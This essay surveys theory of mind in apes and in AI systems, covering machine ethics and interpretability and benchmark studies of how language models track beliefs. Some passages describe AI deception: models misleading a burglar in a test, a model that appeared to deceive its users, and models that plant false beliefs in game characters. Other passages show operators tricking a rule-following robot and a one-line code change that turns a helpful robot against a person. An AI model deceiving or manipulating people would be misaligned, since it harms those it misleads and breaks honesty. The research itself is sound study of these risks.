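Andrews thought the evidence on theory of mind in apes was inconclusive, but two later experiments have strengthened the case that apes have some theory of mind. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans videos in which a person in an ape costume hit a man and hid in one of two haystacks. While the man was out of sight, the attacker left. When the man came back to search, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he would wrongly expect to find the attacker. They couldn't have been looking at the attacker's real position, because the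 attacker had already gone.

An animal that only reads behaviour could predict where someone will search by using the rule that people search where they last saw something. In 2019, Kano and colleagues tested this explanation using barriers that looked alike from a distance. Some apes had learnt from close up that the barrier was opaque, and others that they could see through it. All of them then watched a man go behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object. Judging by their first glances, only the apes that had learnt the barrier was opaque expected him to search in the wrong place. Since both groups watched the same scene, a rule about visible cues can't explain the difference. The apes also had only their own experience of the barrier to go on, which counts against the objection that they had learnt how bodies behave behind it. A first glance is still a weak kind of prediction,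 and researchers have had trouble repeating similar findings with human toddlers.

In 2025, Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported on three bonobos who watched someone hide a treat under a cup. A human partner, who would hand over the treat if he found it, either saw where it went or had his view blocked. The bonobos pointed to the cup sooner and more often when he hadn't seen. They may have understood that he didn't know where the treat was, or they may have learnt that people whose view is blocked don't pick the right cup without help. Pointing is closer to conversation than glancing at a screen is, but the bonobos pointed in order to get food.

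### Tomasello: apes without a "we"

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who also worked on the 2016 experiment, doesn't think such abilities amount to morality. In *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), he accepts that apes understand what others want and see, and that they sympathise with some of them. In his view, apes lack shared intentionality, the ability to pursue a goal as a "we". Partners in a joint project each know both roles and hold themselves and each other to the same standard. Tomasello thinks early humans became partners of this kind when they could no longer find enough food alone. They came to regard one another as equally deserving and to protest when a partner let them down, assuming that the partner knew better. This is close to Darwall's account of claims, and partners know each other's roles much as the players in Mead's ball game do.

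Tomasello, unlike Andrews, argues that each chimpanzee in the Taï hunts takes whichever position gives it the best chance of meat, given where the others already are. He also cites an experiment in which an adult suddenly stopped playing a shared game. Children under two tried to bring the adult back in, while young chimpanzees did not, though the chimpanzees may just have been less interested in human games.

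If Tomasello is right, an ape could pass every test of theory of mind and still be unable to make or answer a claim. This is compatible with step (4), but it gives us less reason to expect that better experiments on what apes know about minds will settle whether apes belong to the moral community.

### Less moral or more responsible

Delon argues that Rowlands's category of moral subjects is unstable, because animals must be either less moral or more responsible than Rowlands claims. On a widely held view of responsibility, people deserve praise or blame for the goodwill, ill will or indifference that their actions show, whether or not they think about right and wrong. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong. He still deserves praise, because he responds to what makes the act right, which is that Jim is a friend and a person. An elephant moved by a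 matriarch's distress seems to respond in the same way. So either the elephant is responsible too, or its motive is not fully moral.

The reasoning that supports praising elephants also allows blaming animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wild chimpanzee, Duane, who wanted a female called Lola to leave the group with him. When she didn't, he beat her and threw her from a tree, and she died. Rowlands can say that Duane's motive was bad but that nobody should blame him. Medieval European courts put animals on trial, and Rowlands takes our reluctance to do so again as a sign that animals are not agents. But if Duane's motive was bad in the same sense as a human killer's, Rowlands needs to explain why blame is out of place.

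Delon considers several solutions. Responsibility might come in degrees, with animals having very little of it. Some philosophers hold that animals answer only to members of their own group. Delon is most inclined to say that people may judge an animal's character, as when they call a dog courageous, without holding it accountable. This solution uses Shoemaker's distinction between attributability and accountability. It seems the best of the three because only accountability requires the animal to understand a demand.

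It also explains why Huckleberry Finn is a poor model for the elephant. Huck plays a cruel trick on Jim and apologises after Jim tells him how much it hurt. If Higgins bit Jane, he might cower when she shouted at him, but meeting Monsó's four conditions would not enable him to understand that she was blaming him for the bite. Monsó's argument shows how a being without theory of mind might be moved by the distress of the woman on the train, but not how it could answer her demand, so it does not refute step (2).

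Simon Fitzpatrick, in *Animal Morality: What is The Debate About?*, argues that researchers mostly agree about what animals do and disagree about how to define "morality". That seems true of the disagreement over whether Higgins is moral or only kind. But whether he can understand a complaint depends on his abilities, not on how we define "morality".

### Those who cannot answer for themselves

If only beings who can answer claims belong to the moral community, it may seem that only they have rights. The philosopher Carl Cohen argued this way in a 1986 defence of medical experiments on animals. He wrote that a right is a claim that one party may exercise against another, and that only beings capable of making and responding to moral claims can have rights. He concluded that animals have none because they lack this capacity, but he accepted that people are obliged to treat them humanely.

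The standard reply is that newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities can't make or respond to moral claims either. If Cohen's premise is true, they have no rights, so experimenting on them would not violate their rights. Since almost everyone rejects this conclusion, they should reject the premise or find a relevant difference between a baby and a dog.

Cohen argued that babies have rights because they belong to a kind of being that has the capacity for moral judgement, even if they lack it as individuals. But a baby is a human being, a primate and a mammal, and Cohen needs a reason for choosing the first of these kinds. The philosopher James Rachels asked what a university should do with a chimpanzee that had learnt to read. It would be odd to reject the chimpanzee because chimpanzees in general can't read, and it is no clearer why an individual should have rights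 because of abilities that it lacks but others of its kind have.

Another defence is that babies will be able to make claims later. This doesn't cover a baby with a fatal illness or a person whose disability permanently prevents them from making claims, yet they too have a right not to be experimented on.

Having a right is best treated as separate from being able to claim it. Joel Feinberg argued in the 1970s that a representative can make a claim for anyone who has interests. A guardian can go to court over an inheritance that belongs to a baby. By the same reasoning, a person can complain on behalf of a dog, since a dog also has interests.

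Cohen's argument is persuasive partly because "moral community" has two senses. In the narrow sense, it is plausible that only those who can answer claims are members. In the wide sense, which covers everyone to whom others owe something, it is plausible that only members have rights. Neither sense makes both premises plausible, so they don't combine into an argument against the rights of animals or babies. The reverse argument fails for the same reason. Babies matter, but that doesn't show that someone can answer a complaint without understanding it.

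Most babies, unlike dogs, will later join the narrow community. A woman of twenty can demand that her parents explain why they neglected her as a baby, but someone else will always have to complain on behalf of a neglected dog.

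## How an artificial agent can represent minds

Step (5) of the argument was that an artificial agent can take part in a moral community only if it can have theory of mind and a concept of itself. Engineers who wanted robots to follow moral rules turned to theory of mind for a more practical reason: people can easily trick a robot that does not represent what they believe or intend. Programmers can give a machine a formula for inferring beliefs from actions, or a simulator for predicting what people will do. A network can also learn to predict other agents by observing them. Language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, keep track of what characters in a story believe, although nobody designed them to.

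### The robot and the soda cans

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines behave ethically. Much of the early work assumed that a robot already had an accurate description of its situation and only had to choose the right action. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that this leaves out much of the difficulty. He imagines a robot with one moral rule, which is never to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is away. An operator who wants it destroyed defeats one design after another:

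- The robot refuses to knock down the red tower, but it obeys when the operator tells it to turn towards the tower and go straight.
- An improved robot foresees what going straight would do, but believes whatever the operator tells it. He says that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green.
- The next robot trusts its own sensors. He says that the owner gave him the tower just before the experiment.
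- The last robot stops believing anything he says once he has given an unethical order. He can't trick it, but a user who merely forgot which tower was which can't explain her mistake to it either.

The last robot fails because it treats a mistaken order like a malicious one. Briggs thinks the robot would need to know whether the operator knows the rule, whether she realises that her order will destroy the tower, and whether she still wants it carried out. It could check by answering "go straight" with a warning that this would knock down the red tower, and an operator who had made a mistake would then take the order back. But a dishonest operator could lie again, and the robot would have to use more of his own statements to judge whether to trust him. Briggs offers no complete solution.

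His reason for wanting theory of mind differs from the one in step (2), which was about answering a claim. This robot needs to understand its operator to apply its own rule correctly, even if the owner of the red tower never complains.

Bello and Bringsjord (2013), in *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, argue that a machine that makes moral judgements needs concepts such as free will, personhood and responsibility, and that philosophers don't agree on any of them. They also doubt that anyone can build a machine that always does the right thing according to some general theory and explains itself in terms people understand. They propose starting from ordinary people's moral concepts and the way human minds produce them. As a first step, they extended an existing computer model of mindreading to help explain people's intuitions about the self and causal responsibility.

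A machine built in this way might understand why "I thought it was sugar" matters to the person it has harmed. But it would reproduce the habits of the people it was modelled on. People in Los Angeles and on Yasawa disagree about when a mistake is an excuse, so the designers would have to decide whose judgements to copy.

### Working backwards from actions to beliefs

In 2009, the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described understanding other people's actions as "inverse planning". Planning leads from beliefs and desires to an action. For example, someone who wants coffee and believes it is in the left cupboard walks to the left. An observer can run the same model backwards and ask which beliefs would have made the walk likely. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

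P(belief | action) = P(action | belief) × P(belief) / P(action)

Here P(belief) is how probable the belief was before the observer saw the action, and P(action | belief) is how likely a person with that belief is to act this way. P(action) is the overall probability of the action, added up over all the beliefs the observer is considering.

Suppose a robot in an office kitchen sees a colleague walk to the left cupboard. It knows that she wants coffee, and it considers it equally likely beforehand that she believes the coffee is on the left or on the right. If she believes it is on the left, the probability that she walks left is 0.9. If she believes it is on the right, the probability is only 0.2, since she might be getting a cup first. The probability that she believes the coffee is on the left is then:

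(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

If she does the same the next morning and nothing else has changed, it rises to about 0.95.

The calculation doesn't use the coffee's real location, so the robot can watch somebody else move the coffee to the right cupboard and still conclude that she thinks it is on the left. It can then predict that she will open the wrong door and that she would be glad to be told. A child has to make the same kind of inference to pass the false-belief task.

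The same method can infer desires, but one action often fits several combinations of belief and desire. If the tea is on the left, the colleague may want tea and know where the coffee is. The robot then has to compare these combinations, and may need to see more of what she does.

The main weakness is that someone has to supply the list of possible beliefs and the probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.2. The robot can't infer a belief that isn't on its list, and the list soon becomes very long. If ten objects could each be in either of two cupboards, the colleague could have any of 1,024 beliefs about where they all are, not counting beliefs about what other people believe. The method also assumes that people act fairly sensibly on their beliefs, so it will misread someone who walks left out of habit.

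### A helpful robot and a one-line change

Before acting, robots developed by the roboticist Alan Winfield use an internal simulation to predict what would happen next, including what a nearby person would do and how she would be affected.

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a robot of this kind and the problem it raises. Winfield (2016) explains the set-up, in which a human and a robot face two buttons. They press a button by moving onto it. The correct button brings a reward and the other brings a penalty. The experimenters tell the robot which is correct, but the human has to guess. If she heads for the correct button, the robot does nothing. If she heads for the wrong one, it points to the other and she changes course.

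Changing one line of code makes the robot competitive or aggressive. Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* points out that almost everything else stays the same, including the robot's ability to predict the results of its own and the human's actions. Elektor's *The difference between a good robot and an evil robot* describes a version of the game with a ball hidden under a shell, in which the competitive robot can use what it knows to uncover the ball before the human has chosen. A robot programmed to make the human lose could use the same predictions to point her to the wrong shell.

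The robot's designers assumed only that the human wants to win and doesn't know the answer, so the robot would keep pointing even if she were losing on purpose to let a child win. But the robot could use a better model of her mind to harm her more effectively, so improving the model wouldn't remove the problem. Winfield wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018) that he had come to doubt whether it was wise to build ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots. He worried that unscrupulous people would tamper with it.

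### A network that learns to predict other agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a neural network called the ToMnet, which learns to predict what artificial agents will do by observing many of them, so possible beliefs don't have to be written down in advance. Training gives the network what they call a general theory of mind, which consists of predictions about how all the agents in the training set tend to behave. For each new agent, the network condenses the behaviour it has observed into a list of numbers, its agent-specific theory of mind. *ToMCAT* (2025), which extends the method to teams, compares the general part to a Bayesian prior that the network updates as it observes a particular teammate.

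Some of the agents could see only part of their surroundings, so their beliefs could become false. The ToMnet learned to account for false beliefs without anyone labelling what the agents believed. For example, if an object moved while an agent couldn't see it, the network could predict that the agent would go to the old location. The ToMnet could also infer from behaviour alone what different agents could see.

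A sceptic can object, as with apes, that the network may have learned only that agents return to where they last saw something. But besides testing a neural network's behaviour, researchers can look inside it and change what they find. They have done this most thoroughly with language models.

### Reading beliefs inside a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large amount of text. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and revises these lists in a series of layers. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, the numbers for "bat" may at first represent both the sport and animal meanings, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. Developers usually train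 the model further to follow instructions, but representing anyone's beliefs isn't an explicit goal of the basic training in prediction.

A linear probe is a simple test of whether activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers record the activations for many examples and fit a formula such as σ(w · x + b), where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. If the formula works on examples it wasn't fitted to, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read.

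*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used probes on Mistral-7B, a fairly small model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and tried to read from each attention head whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think it was.

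Many attention heads carried accurate information about what was true. Most carried none about Noor's view, but it could be predicted with over 80% accuracy from a group of heads in the middle layers. Some heads carried both kinds of information. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar information about a protagonist's beliefs in a model that processes video as well as text, though only in a simple grid world.

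Zhu and colleagues describe the true version of events as the model's own belief, because the model has read the whole story. This is a limited sense of "self". The model distinguishes what Noor thinks from what happened, but it needn't represent itself as having a view, which step (3) requires.

### Changing the beliefs

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

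Zhu and colleagues shifted the models' activations in the direction their probes associated with false statements that a character believes. On questions about characters with false beliefs, Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66%, while random shifts of the same kind made no difference. Its accuracy on characters with true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. DeepSeek-7B improved from 47% to 74% on false beliefs, but the share of stories for which it answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%. The shift may therefore have mostly made DeepSeek more likely to answer that characters are mistaken.

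The direction found using questions about belief also helped with questions about what a character would do. Mistral's accuracy on the actions of mistaken characters rose from 30% to 40%. This suggests that the model uses some of the same information to work out beliefs and actions, as people do in the Sally-Anne task.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which much larger models track what characters believe. One of these models has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model seems to mark each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. When asked what Carla believes is in the cup, it uses these marks to find the right drink, a process the researchers call a lookback. Similarly, a cloakroom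 attendant finds a coat by matching its ticket to the owner's.

The best evidence comes from combining two stories. In the second, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied activations from the end of that story's question into the same place in the original:

- Copied at a late layer, they changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", because they already contained the drink.
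- Copied at an earlier layer, they changed it to "beer", which is the wrong answer to both questions.

"Beer" makes sense if the earlier activations contain only the instruction to fetch the *first* drink, which the model then carried out in the original story. That answer would be hard to explain if the model were just matching names with drinks.

In other stories, a sentence stated whether one character could see what the other was doing. When Bob couldn't see Carla, the correct answer about what he believed was in her cup was "unknown". After the researchers replaced the model's activations for that sentence with ones from a story in which he could see her, the model named Carla's drink. It therefore uses information about who saw what to work out who believes what. Prakash and colleagues used only short, two-character stories that the model answered correctly, so their results show how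 it succeeds but don't measure how often. They also caution against taking the results as evidence of moral agency.

### Separating belief from fact

Two papers from the summer of 2026 examine how language models keep a character's belief separate from the facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used very short texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found that one part of the activations, which they call a slot, holds a colour, whether somebody believes it or it is true. Another part, which they call a router, acts where the question is asked and selects either Anna's colour or the real one.

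Copying a router from a different text made the model switch from the true colour to the believed one, or the reverse, in every case. The answer was always a colour from the original text, so the copying had not just transferred a colour from the other text. Removing the belief router from one model reduced its accuracy about what Anna thought from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

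Their work also illustrates why probes need to be followed by interventions. A probe on the activations for the colour word could classify the colour perfectly as what Anna believed or what was true. But changing the slot at that word affected answers about both belief and reality, so the slot was not what distinguished belief from reality.

Steele and colleagues also used texts that never state what a character believes. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about what colour she thinks the cup is in 99% of cases. The researchers varied the order of events, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. However, they used only a few sentence patterns and never asked the model what Carol would do.

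*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that an AI research system designed and ran itself. The system gave language models a fact they had probably learned in training, such as the location of the 2026 World Cup final, and told them that James believes something else. In Pythia-1B, a small model, switching off one attention head reduced accuracy about James's belief from 86% to 34%, with little effect on accuracy about the facts. Switching off a different group of heads reduced accuracy about the facts from 78% to 21%, while accuracy about James's belief rose to 100%.

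The heads that support answers about James may only help the model repeat the place it has just read, since the text states what he believes. This would also explain why the ability to answer about him appears early in training, well before the ability to retain the facts, and why those answers became perfect when the model could no longer retain the facts. The story about Carol is a better test of theory of mind because it does not state the answer.

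### Training a model to treat others as itself

Most of these experiments study how a model distinguishes another person's view from the facts. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) instead tried to reduce the difference between how a model represents itself and how it represents others. They took the idea from research suggesting that people's brains respond similarly to their own pain and to other people's, and that this overlap is greater in very altruistic people and smaller in people with psychopathic traits.

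They tested for deception with a story in which the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal the same valuable item. Only the model knows which room it is in, and Bob asks. Sending him to the room with the cheap item counts as deceptive. For training, they used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was recommending a room to itself or to Bob, and adjusted the model so that its activations for the two became more alike. The table shows how often three models, from smallest to largest, gave deceptive answers:

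| Model | Before training | When asked to be honest | After training | After training, in a treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect, while the training had a large one. The two larger models also stopped deceiving Bob in a treasure hunt that the training hadn't covered, but the smallest model didn't. The larger models' scores on a general test of ability fell slightly.

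A model might seem honest only because it could no longer tell itself from Bob and had lost track of who was asking. To check for this, the researchers described a situation in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and asked where Bob thought it was. After training, two of the models still answered correctly every time, and the largest did so 95% of the time.

The training made the models answer Bob as they would answer themselves, which is not quite the same as making them honest or considerate. It gives a model no reason to treat a burglar differently from a friend, though a decent person might well refuse to tell a burglar where the valuables are. It could also encourage the mistake of the man in boots who asks only how much he would mind being trodden on. The check with Bob covers only his beliefs, not his wants or feelings, so it can't show whether the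 training causes this mistake.

### Tiehen's objection

The philosopher Justin Tiehen denies that language models have any theory of mind. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues as follows:

1. No system can learn what causes what from statistical associations alone. It has to start with some assumptions about causes.
2. Language models learn from statistical associations and start with no such assumptions.
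3. So language models don't understand causes.
4. Theory of mind is a theory about causes. For example, beliefs and desires combine to cause actions, and injuries cause pain.
5. So language models lack theory of mind.
6. Asserting, promising or apologising requires intentions about what the listener will think, as Grice held.
7. So language models can't do any of these things.

The first three steps come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates them with church records from Murcia, Spain, where rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The records alone can't show whether prayer brings rain, and the likely explanation is that droughts led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is higher than P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) is not, where "do" means that somebody makes the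 prayer happen instead of just observing it.

Tiehen thinks language models do well on false-belief tasks because they have learned how *words* such as "belief" and "pain" go together. People have to infer another person's pain, but a model can find the word "pain" in text.

The second premise is doubtful because text reports experiments and explains causes, as well as recording which events occur together. Someone who has never prayed for rain can learn from the study of Murcia that prayer probably doesn't bring it. Many models also receive further training in which people rate their answers, which is closer to acting and seeing what follows. Tiehen starts from Pearl's view, though he acknowledges that other researchers are more optimistic. He also assumes that people use a theory to understand minds. If Goldman is right that they use simulation, the fourth premise needs a new defence.

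Keller and Eisenmann argue more generally that a simple training objective doesn't show that the resulting abilities are simple. They describe research on stories in which a character looks at a transparent bag with a misleading label. Models often predicted that the label would fool the character, but many of these errors disappeared when the story explained that the character could see inside the bag. Those errors came from a lack of knowledge about transparent bags rather than about beliefs.

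Tiehen also argues that a model with theory of mind would use it constantly, by lying, threatening or pleading to get what it wanted. He would find regular deception much more convincing than test scores, and grants that a 2024 experiment in which a model appeared to deceive its users may be relevant. The models that misled Bob are weaker evidence, because the researchers had told them to want the item. But a lack of scheming isn't good evidence against theory of mind either, because a model might understand people well and want nothing from them.

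The intervention experiments are evidence against part of Tiehen's case. If models had learned only which words tend to follow "thinks", changing whom Carol saw should not reliably change their answers about what she believes. The models combine what happened with who saw it, and Mistral uses related information to predict what people will do. A causal theory of mind would include these connections.

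Tiehen can still reply that the experiments show what causes the *model's* answers, not that the model understands anything as a cause. In all these stories, the association "people who see something usually believe it" gives the same answer as the causal claim "seeing something makes people believe it". They would give different answers if a hypnotist made Carol believe that the cup was blue. A system that had learned only the association might infer that she had probably seen Anna paint it, while one that understood the cause would attribute her belief to the hypnotist and not treat it as evidence of what she had seen. The experiments with Noor, Bob and Carol did not include a case like this.

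## How well language models track what others know and what they themselves know

The experiments with Noor, Bob and Carol examined how language models reach correct answers about beliefs. They don't show how often models answer correctly, or whether a model that can state what somebody believes will also act on that knowledge. Both matter for step (5), and so does what a model knows about itself. The man on the train has to work out what the woman believes, move his foot, and realise that he had failed to see her.

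### The dispute over false-belief stories

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised the answers. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4, the best of the eleven models Kosinski tested, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

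Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had already shown that small changes to such stories, such as making the bag transparent, could reverse GPT-3.5's results. Ullman argued that researchers should start sceptical and give striking failures more weight than a good average score. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, quote Kosinski's reply that Ullman had picked two of the forty tasks and written eight new versions in which the character's belief was true. Eight stories are too few to show how often a model fails, but they do show what kind of mistake it makes. GPT-3.5 had apparently learned to expect characters in such stories to be wrong, rather than to work out what they could see.

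In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as people or better on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. Keller and Eisenmann point out that many of the published tasks were probably in GPT-4's training data. Street, Siy and colleagues avoided this problem in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) by writing their own questions about nested mental states. Of the five models they tested, GPT-4 matched adults overall and Flan-PaLM came close. GPT-4 did better than adults on sixth-order questions, but this may be weak evidence of social understanding. An everyday apology needs no more than four levels of nesting, so a sixth-order question partly tests the ability to parse long sentences.

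### Saying what someone believes and acting on it

Hu and colleagues argue that many of these tests rely on the assumption that a good score proves the ability they are meant to measure. A model could also score well by recognising a familiar kind of story. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) therefore tested more strictly, for a consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, whether or not it resembled the human one. GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed another with the same logical structure. Its predictions of what people would do also often did not match its inferences about what they were thinking. The robot in the office kitchen could not be inconsistent in this way, because it uses the same probabilities to predict actions and to infer beliefs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may be more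 consistent.

A model can also describe someone's state of mind correctly and then respond to it badly. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that existing tests measure literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. People who deal with a model usually care more about functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to what others do. The researchers had models play simple games with very simple partners and found that a model could be good at either kind and poor at the other. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a model might correctly predict that its partner will play rock again and still not play paper.

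*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in stories about everyday situations in which one person lacks a piece of information. For example, a model might answer that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, yet predict that she will put it back on the shelf. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this the knowing-doing gap.

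Language models can answer questions about a story correctly and still misstate what its characters know. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, asked nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to read short stories and write down what every character believed. In one story, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but record that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket, although he did not see her move it. In some cases, models answered every question about a story correctly but wrote that a character knew about an event that happened while she was away.

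Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring about 62 on a scale where 100 would mean a perfect match with the reference list of beliefs. This score is less bad than it looks, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the reference lists, had scored only about 73 when Bawatneh and colleagues compared its lists with lists written by people. Sensible readers can also disagree about which beliefs are worth recording.

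### Giving someone a false belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, directly compared knowing what others believe with acting on that knowledge. The player receives a list of what characters should end up believing and moves people and objects until they believe it, instead of answering questions about a story. For example, to make Olivia believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception, the player can put her and the laptop in the break room together, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or up to three such goals at once.

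The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about what each character believed. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. On the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, the results were:

| | Answered all the questions | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
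| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

Two older models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never created a false belief. Three of the models in the table understood the stories about as well as GPT-5 did but were much worse at producing the beliefs. Part of this gap must come from planning, since a player has to take many steps and get every belief right at once. GPT-5 had no gap, and in 74 tasks it created beliefs that it could not fully describe when it read about them.

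GPT-5 also did better than the forty people, whom the researchers had recruited online and screened with two practice tasks. Its success varied more than theirs when the same kind of task had a different setting, such as a wedding reception instead of a hotel, which suggests it relied more on the wording. The characters were much easier to manage than real people, because they went wherever the player sent them and believed exactly what they saw.

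All the models and the people were better at giving someone a true belief than a false one. This difference probably reflects the difficulty of the task, since giving someone a false belief involves hiding things from them as well as showing them things. Slater and colleagues take the difference as a good sign for safety, but it probably isn't evidence of whether a model is reluctant to deceive.

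In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could anticipate an opponent who was also trying to anticipate them. They used a 150-round inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 scored about as well as people in the role of employee. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse, but all three improved when they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and GPT-4.1 reached the human level.

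The improvement didn't always come from predicting the opponent better. DeepSeek and Gemini both earned more, though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Before the change, DeepSeek had worked in only about 1% of rounds, so just varying its choices may have made it harder to exploit. The evidence for GPT-5 is stronger. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with opponents who reasoned at three different depths, it beat the human average against each of them. It did best against the most sophisticated opponent, while people did somewhat worse against more sophisticated ones.

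### Agreeing on a word with a stranger

Outwitting an opponent takes some insight into other minds, but so does co-operating with a partner who lacks information. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used a game based on Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without communicating because they stand out. One player takes the role of a tailor and the other that of a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they pick the same one. The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

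- If each knows the other's job, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows, the tailor should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric.
- If neither knows, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

Each of the fourteen models played 90 games with a copy of itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the others, mainly small downloadable models such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, did so in only about 20–30% of games when just one player knew the other's job. The informed player usually erred by picking a word that made sense only to someone with the same information.

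When neither player knew the other's job, most models nearly always failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless instructed to consider what the other player knew. Usually, at least one player chose the word that fitted its own job. But "bicycle" may not be the only reasonable answer. A tailor might guess from the word "scalpel" that the partner is a surgeon and choose "stitches". Rocca and colleagues also didn't test human players, who might find this situation hard too.

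### Ask, tell or pass

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, put knowledge of others and knowledge of oneself into the same game. The model is player A and has a teammate, B, and two opponents, C and D. They start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. Anyone in the room sees everything that happens there, while a player who has left learns only who goes in and out. After a few events, the game announces which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, A can do one of three things:

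- ask another player what is in a container, which costs half a point
- tell another player what is in it, truthfully or not, which also costs half a point
- pass, which costs nothing.

The game contains four tasks, each built around a distinction that A has to make:

| Task | A should pass if ... | A should act if ... |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | A must answer and is still in the room | A must answer but has left while others stayed: ask B |
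| Teammate's knowledge | B must answer and is still in the room | B must answer but left and missed a change: tell B |
| Teammate's true or false belief | B has left, but what B last saw is still true | B has left, and what B last saw is now false: tell B |
| Teammate or opponent | the other player involved is an opponent | the other player is B: ask or tell B |

If an opponent has to answer, lying also counts as a success. A player who always gave the same one of the two plausible responses would score 50% on each task.

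Ackerman tested ten people and 28 models from seven developers, all released since May 2024. The people did well on all four tasks. They came from online groups interested in AI alignment and were probably better than average at such puzzles, so Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the tasks are clear and possible.

The models' results depended heavily on whether they could write out their reasoning before acting. When they couldn't, they had to choose an action in a single pass through their layers. Under this constraint, recent models matched people at tracking what others knew, but no model did much better than chance at tracking what it knew itself, and newer models did no better at this than older ones.

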